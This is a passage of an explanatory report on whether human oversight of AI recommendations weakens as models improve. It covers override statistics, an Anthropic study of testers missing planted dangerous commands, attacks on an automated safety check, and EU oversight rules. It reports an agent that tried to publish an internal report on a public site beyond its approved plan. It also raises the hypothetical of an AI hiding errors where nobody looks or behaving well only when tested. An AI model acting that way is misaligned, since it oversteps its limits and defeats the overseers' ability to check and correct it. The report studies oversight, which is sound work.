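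The conclusion in the title, that you may never know, depends on the doctor ignoring cases without a known outcome. In an appendix, de Véricourt and Gurkan show that the doctor eventually learns the truth if every outcome becomes visible, or if the doctor draws the right conclusions from cases whose outcomes stay hidden. Demand planners see every outcome, because they can compare each forecast with sales. Lenders could see more outcomes by approving a small random sample of the applicants they would normally refuse, though some of those loans would go bad.

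The economic model also assumes that the machine never changes. In practice it can, and a manager who has stopped checking may be slow to notice. In the earlier example, a company could check a random 200 of every 10,000 recommendations for $1,000. The manager would find about one error in each batch if the machine were wrong 1% of the time, and about four if the error rate rose to 4%. Most of these checks would not pay for themselves through the errors they caught, but the company would learn from them when full review had become worthwhile again.

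## Whether the record predicts a gradual loss of oversight as AI improves

A company that follows the review rule will check its model less as the model improves, and will often save money by doing so. The worry about AI is that many such choices, each sensible on its own, will leave people approving analyses they can no longer judge. The argument has four premises:

1. As AI analyses improve, people override them less often, and the overrides that remain are less often right.
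2. Organizations respond by cutting the time and discretion they allow for review.
3. People then lose the skill and information they would need to disagree.
4. They keep formal authority over decisions, while real authority moves elsewhere.

The Effective Altruism Forum post *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* concludes that people will find more capable AI systems harder to supervise.

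### Do overrides become rarer and worse?

People doing the same task seem to follow a model more closely when it is better. This happened in the laboratory experiments with recruiters and with the queue of customers waiting for jokes, and the retail planners studied by McKinley and colleagues made smaller adjustments as their algorithm improved. But model quality explains much less of the difference between companies, since Organon's managers overrode a carefully chosen model far more often than the British-based retailer's forecasters overrode a system without AI.

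There is a mathematical reason to expect worse overrides:

share of overrides that are right = e × c ÷ (e × c + (1 − e) × f)

Here e is the share of recommendations that are wrong, c is the catch rate (the share of wrong recommendations the manager overrides), and f is the share of sound recommendations the manager overrides. In the worked example at the start, these were 10%, 30% and about 2.2%, so 60% of the overrides fell on wrong recommendations. If the model improves until e is 1%, and c and f stay the same, that share drops to 12%. An executive who judged the manager by this figure might well conclude that the manager mostly interferes and withdraw the discretion to override, even though the manager spots errors as well as before.

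Forecasting records do not clearly show that oversight declines as AI improves. About half of the grocery planners' changes to machine-learning forecasts improved accuracy. The share was similar for changes based on market intelligence at the British-based drug company, which had a simpler system. The grocery planners did better when they knew something the system did not. The comparison is rough because the businesses differ, but it suggests that overrides will get worse mainly if AI systems acquire the information that only managers have now.

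### Do organizations cut review?

Amazon took most ordering decisions away from its buyers, and Zalando's pricing managers approve thousands of prices at a time. Economic models predict such changes whenever a check costs more than it saves. By contrast, Zara and the British-based drug company left the final decision with their staff, and the Chinese small-business lender brought loan officers back.

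Nobody has counted how many companies cut human review and how many restored it, so these cases show that organizations sometimes cut review but not that they usually do. Since companies mostly returned decisions to people after a visible problem, a gradual loss of oversight is most likely where a model's errors are hard to see, which is also where a good reviewer would be most useful.

### Do people lose skill and information?

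The evidence that managers lose skill is weak. The main study comes from medicine, and its interpretation is disputed. None of the companies tested their managers' unaided judgement before and after introducing a model.

Loss of information is more plausible, although the evidence is indirect. The car-parts buyers who added value on new products probably did so because they talked to suppliers. When Amazon moved its short sales promotions to an online portal, its buyers lost the phone calls in which a brand might have mentioned an upcoming advertising campaign. If a company automates these conversations along with the decisions, its buyers immediately lose their private information, even if they remain as skilled as before.

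The loss of oversight need not be permanent. The Chinese lender's new officers made loans that were nearly as profitable as the same loans would have been on the AI system's terms. But the lender could still hire people and find applicants willing to talk for half an hour. Rebuilding human review would be harder if every lender had stopped training officers years earlier.

### Who gets the real authority?

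The fourth premise has the most support. Marketing managers in the 1980s treated a model's results as if they were data, and the European Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself count as the decision when a lender relies heavily on it.

In nearly all the business cases, however, the authority managers lost went to other people. Amazon's senior leaders set the targets for hands-off ordering. RealPage's staff designed the rules for rejecting a rent, and Zalando's staff presumably chose the limits on its algorithm's discounts. Leavitt and Whisler predicted in 1958 that computers would return decisions to the top of the company. Even if no manager reads a price, it may still serve an objective that an executive chose and can change.

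The record is therefore much better evidence that middle managers can lose control than that people in general will. People in general would lose control only if executives also depended on AI analyses they could not judge when they set objectives and decided whether the system was meeting them. Hardly any of the studies covered executives.

### Approving an AI agent's actions

The closest current data come from AI agents, which carry out a task in many steps and may ask permission along the way. Claude Code, an agent from the AI company Anthropic that writes and runs software, used to ask the user to approve each action by default. Each request works like a recommendation that the user can accept or override.

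According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. This alone proves little, since most of the requests are probably safe. Anthropic therefore measured the catch rate. It hired 1,053 professional testers for what they knew was a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one request was replaced on screen by a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Anthropic also ran the same commands past an automated check. The published totals imply these results:

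| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers' catch rate was 13.6%, compared with 89% for the automated check. The testers' rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Testers who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest, so repetition may not explain the whole drop.

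Anthropic used these results to justify a change it had commercial reasons to want. In August 2026 it began making "auto mode" the default for individual and team customers. In this mode, the automated check replaces most requests for permission. The testers had no project of their own to protect, so real developers may be more careful. But among sessions in real use that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

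The same users were far more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude proposed before starting work. A rejection may mean only that the user wanted something different, but it suggests that the user read the plan. People apparently still exercise judgement when an AI system asks them one substantial question instead of many small ones.

However, approving a plan cannot replace checking the steps. In one incident inside Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, where an automated check stopped it. Someone who had approved the plan to upload the report would have had no reason to expect Claude to try publishing it.

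Users also hand over more control as they gain experience. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* cites an earlier Anthropic study in which new users let the agent approve all its own actions about 20% of the time, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes a steady accumulation of trust, but adds that some users may simply have been changing a default setting they disliked. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* notes that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. They stop approving every step but still watch and intervene. We don't know whether they interrupt at the right moments.

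### Forecasters who are barely ahead

A reviewer is most obviously useful when he or she knows better than the model. In forecasting world events, that advantage has almost gone. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' score against the professionals, where zero means that the teams did equally well:

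| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals' lead in summer 2026 was so small that it could easily be due to chance. Individual professionals still took the top four places on the leaderboard and six of the top ten, but they had held nine of the top ten the season before. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* uses a different test to compare AI with people who have exceptional forecasting records, and it also finds no clear human lead.

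Equal accuracy does not make the person useless, because the person and the AI may make different mistakes. Suppose their errors have the same variance and a correlation of r. Averaging the two forecasts gives:

variance of the average's error = variance of either one's error × (1 + r) ÷ 2

If the person's and the AI's forecasts are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation (r) of 0.6, averaging the forecasts cuts the error variance by 20%. If the person starts from the AI's forecast and barely changes it, r approaches 1 and the gain disappears. The gain also shrinks as the AI becomes more accurate than the person. If the person's error variance is four times the AI's, the person's forecast still helps a little when the errors are uncorrelated, but it should get no weight once r reaches 0.5.

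Metaculus questions are about public events, on which nobody has much private information. A manager who knows that a customer has cancelled has that advantage, but few managers forecast as well as these professionals.

### How current AI differs from older models

The older models produced a number, while current AI systems can also produce an argument for it, which probably makes people less likely to object. In the puzzle experiment, people followed about 80% of a chatbot's confident wrong answers. But reasons can also help, as loan officers who saw the main factors behind a recommendation chose their overrides better. However, an essay written to convince, unlike a list of the factors a model used, may not reflect how the system reached its answer. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), lists the belief that explanations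 improve oversight among several flawed assumptions, though it also recommends making decisions explainable.

Current systems also work across many tasks, and few reviewers will be expert in all of them. An AI system that reads a company's emails and contracts may detect the cancelled order before the manager hears of it, which would leave the manager with less private information. But the manager can also tell the system what it has missed and ask for a new analysis, much as merchants in the second car-parts experiment supplied news about demand and the algorithm weighed the costs. If managers work this way, recorded overrides could almost vanish while their influence remains strong.

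AI systems can check one another, which reduces errors but also weakens the case for human review. In Anthropic's test, the automated check missed 116 dangerous commands, and testers caught only 6 of those. At their overall rate they would have caught about 16, so these commands seem to have been harder for people to spot too. Adding a person to the automated check would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

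The checker itself also has to be checked. Apollo Research, an outside firm, tested Anthropic's check by building attacks to get past it. After Anthropic strengthened the check, the share of these attacks that it missed fell from 12% to 7%. In this kind of testing, people oversee the whole system instead of single decisions, much as in the "effective challenge" that American bank supervisors recommend.

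Unlike monthly demand forecasts, many of the analyses companies now want from AI concern decisions with slow feedback or none, such as whether to enter a market. Suppose a company makes ten large decisions a year, of which 60% succeed without AI and 70% with it. To detect the difference reliably, it would need about 350 decisions made with AI and 350 made without it, which would take 70 years. Managers will therefore have to rely on reputation and on how convincing an analysis looks. Those who initially trust the system will rarely see the kind of error that turned laboratory participants against a model, while those who distrust it may never learn that it is good. Which group is larger will probably depend on how well AI performs on tasks where results are visible.

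The last difference would matter most. A demand model can have the wrong objective, but it does not try to get past its reviewer. An AI system with aims of its own might put errors where nobody looks, or behave well whenever it suspected a test, and random checks would then overstate its reliability. This would make review more necessary but less effective. The nearest parallel in the business record is the loan officers who edited applicants' details until the bank's system approved them. Aghion and Tirole's theory also fits such an AI system better than it fits a forecasting model, because it describes an agent with preferences who chooses what to propose. Override records cannot show how often people would catch an AI system that was trying to mislead them.

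### From one company to a whole society

The best-known argument for a gradual loss of control concerns whole societies. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people. Voters and consumers steer these systems deliberately, but states also need productive taxpayers, as well as officials and soldiers who might refuse an order. If AI does this work, states and companies will have less reason to look after people. The paper compares this with states that are funded by oil revenue and depend less on their citizens.

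A company that gains from replacing workers can also use the money to influence politics, and a government that pays out AI profits to its citizens gains power over them. None of this requires an AI system to seek power. People might live comfortably but have little say or, in the extreme case, struggle to meet basic needs.

Managers' review of AI recommendations is only a small part of this argument, so the record of overrides cannot confirm or refute it as a whole. A company could catch every error its AI made and still replace most of its staff, which would reduce society's need for workers. A supermarket's managers could approve every stock order its AI proposed, while customers continued to decide what sold.

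The record of overrides bears on one way oversight could gradually be lost, which is through competition. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that keep strict human oversight to lose out to those that hand over control. The field experiments suggest that this depends on the kind of oversight. Buyers' vetoes lost money in one car-parts experiment, while merchants' forecast changes made money in the other. Competition should therefore discourage vetoes like the buyers' and encourage changes like the merchants'.

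Careful companies are at a greater disadvantage when failures are rare. In the earlier example, a pricing model failed once every five years on average. About 37% of companies using such a model would go five years without a failure. Those that had dropped human review would have saved money and might look better run than competitors that kept it. Some of those competitors might go out of business before the failures happened.

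Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios of this kind are too mechanical. They assume that each change reinforces the next and that society slides toward disaster without serious opposition. Historically, people have interpreted new technologies, organized for and against them, and changed how others used them. Jedlička expects similar conflict over AI, and thinks it could bring sudden change before the most advanced systems arrive. The paper compares this to a bank run, in which customers can make a bank fail just by expecting it to.

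The criticism is partly fair. Amazon's warehouse managers resisted its staffing software, the US government sued RealPage, and the Chinese lender reversed its automation. But Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice the problem and coordinate to stop it, and they think this would be difficult because companies, states and individuals would each have reasons to keep adopting AI. They also cite the political scientist Allan Dafoe's argument that economic and military competition can constrain the overall outcome even when everyone is temporarily free to make less competitive choices.

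The disagreement is about whether opposition can change the long-run direction or only delay it. Neither paper offers a test of this. In the business cases, opposition was common but usually followed a visible harm. This gives some support to Jedlička where harms are obvious, and to Kulveit and colleagues where they build up unnoticed.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

The best-supported remedy is to concentrate review on high-stakes decisions. In the second car-parts experiment, nearly all the benefit came from the most profitable products. Claude Code's users questioned plans far more often than single commands, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. But the stakes are hard to know in advance. A harmless-looking command can delete a database, so a person or a program has to sort the cases first, and a sorting error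 can leave a serious case unreviewed.

Planting errors is the best way to measure the catch rate, and Anthropic's study shows that a company can do it safely on a large scale. About 100 planted errors are enough to estimate a catch rate to within ten percentage points, so most companies would have to pool results from several managers. The planted errors also have to resemble real ones. There is less evidence that planting errors improves review. It could if managers earned a bonus for each planted error they found, but none of the studies tried this.

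A company could also ask people to record their own judgement before they see the recommendation. This makes them look at the case, and their errors are more likely to differ from the AI's, which is valuable according to the averaging formula. But it takes about as long as deciding without AI. People also tend to give their own first answer too much weight, as the national security professionals did when they discounted good advice. None of the field trials covered here tested whether judging first raises the catch rate. Judging first seems best suited to a few important decisions, or to a random sample that also keeps managers in practice.

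Requiring managers to give reasons for acceptances as well as rejections would correct the bias in rules like RealPage's, but it has the least direct evidence supporting it. If managers had to explain every acceptance, many would probably write the same sentence each time or have an AI system write it. It would be harder for them to evade questions about a random sample of their decisions, asked soon after each decision.

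### EU duties in December 2026

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, but the main duty does not apply yet. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much, override its output, and stop it. For some systems that identify people from biometric data, at least two people must separately confirm a match.

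These duties were due to apply from August 2026. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that an amending regulation, in force since 27 July, postponed them. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. The article is meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, so it will probably not cover most of the demand forecasts, prices and stock orders in the business record.

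Three narrower sets of rules matter sooner:

- **Automated decisions about people.** The General Data Protection Regulation, on which the SCHUFA judgment rests, still limits decisions based solely on automated processing. A separate proposal to change the EU's data and privacy rules was still going through the legislative process in mid-2026, according to the law firm DLA Piper.
- **Consumer credit.** A directive whose rules apply from 20 November 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Published in OJ CCD II* (2023), gives applicants a right to human intervention when a lender automates the credit assessment. Mondaq's *Consumer Credit Directive II* explains that they can ask for an explanation, give their own view and request a review of the decision.
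- **Platform work.** Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the Platform Work Directive into national law, as Parekh and Bell, in *EU Platform Work Directive*, note. It covers companies that organize work through an app or website, such as delivery services. A person must make any decision to close a worker's account.

The second and third of these are directives, so people's exact rights depend on each country's law.

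The platform directive most directly addresses the kind of pressure Amazon's buyers faced. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the people who oversee automated decisions must have the training and authority to override them, and companies may not dismiss or discipline them for doing that job. Companies must also evaluate the effects of these decisions at least every two years.

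The AI Act relies more on awareness of over-reliance. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act focuses on the companies that provide AI systems and does not adequately address how design and working conditions cause over-reliance. The evidence on workload supports this criticism, since a forecaster with 22 seconds per forecast may know the danger and still have no time to check. None of the provisions described here requires a company to measure how many errors its reviewers catch.

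### What would confirm or refute the prediction

A falling override rate would not settle the matter, since it can reflect either better models or less review. These observations would be more informative:

| What to observe | Supports the prediction if | Counts against it if |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate for planted errors as models improve, with workload unchanged | it falls | it holds steady |
| Overrides after a model gets worse | they stay rare | they soon increase |
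| Accuracy of people working without the model | it declines over years of use | it does not change |
| Time for each review of a high-stakes decision | it shrinks as overrides become rarer | companies protect it |
| Response to costly errors that outsiders never noticed | the company leaves its process alone | it restores time or discretion |

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking, across whole societies, the share of major corporate decisions made primarily by AI and the amount of money AI systems spend without supervision. The first measure needs a definition of "made primarily by AI", because a person will formally approve many of these decisions. One reasonable definition would count AI as the main decision-maker for a type of decision if the people approving it miss nine out of ten serious errors planted as a test. Anthropic's testers came close to that threshold, missing 86% of the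 dangerous commands. Repeating the test with later models and the same number of requests per session would begin to show whether the catch rate falls as AI improves.
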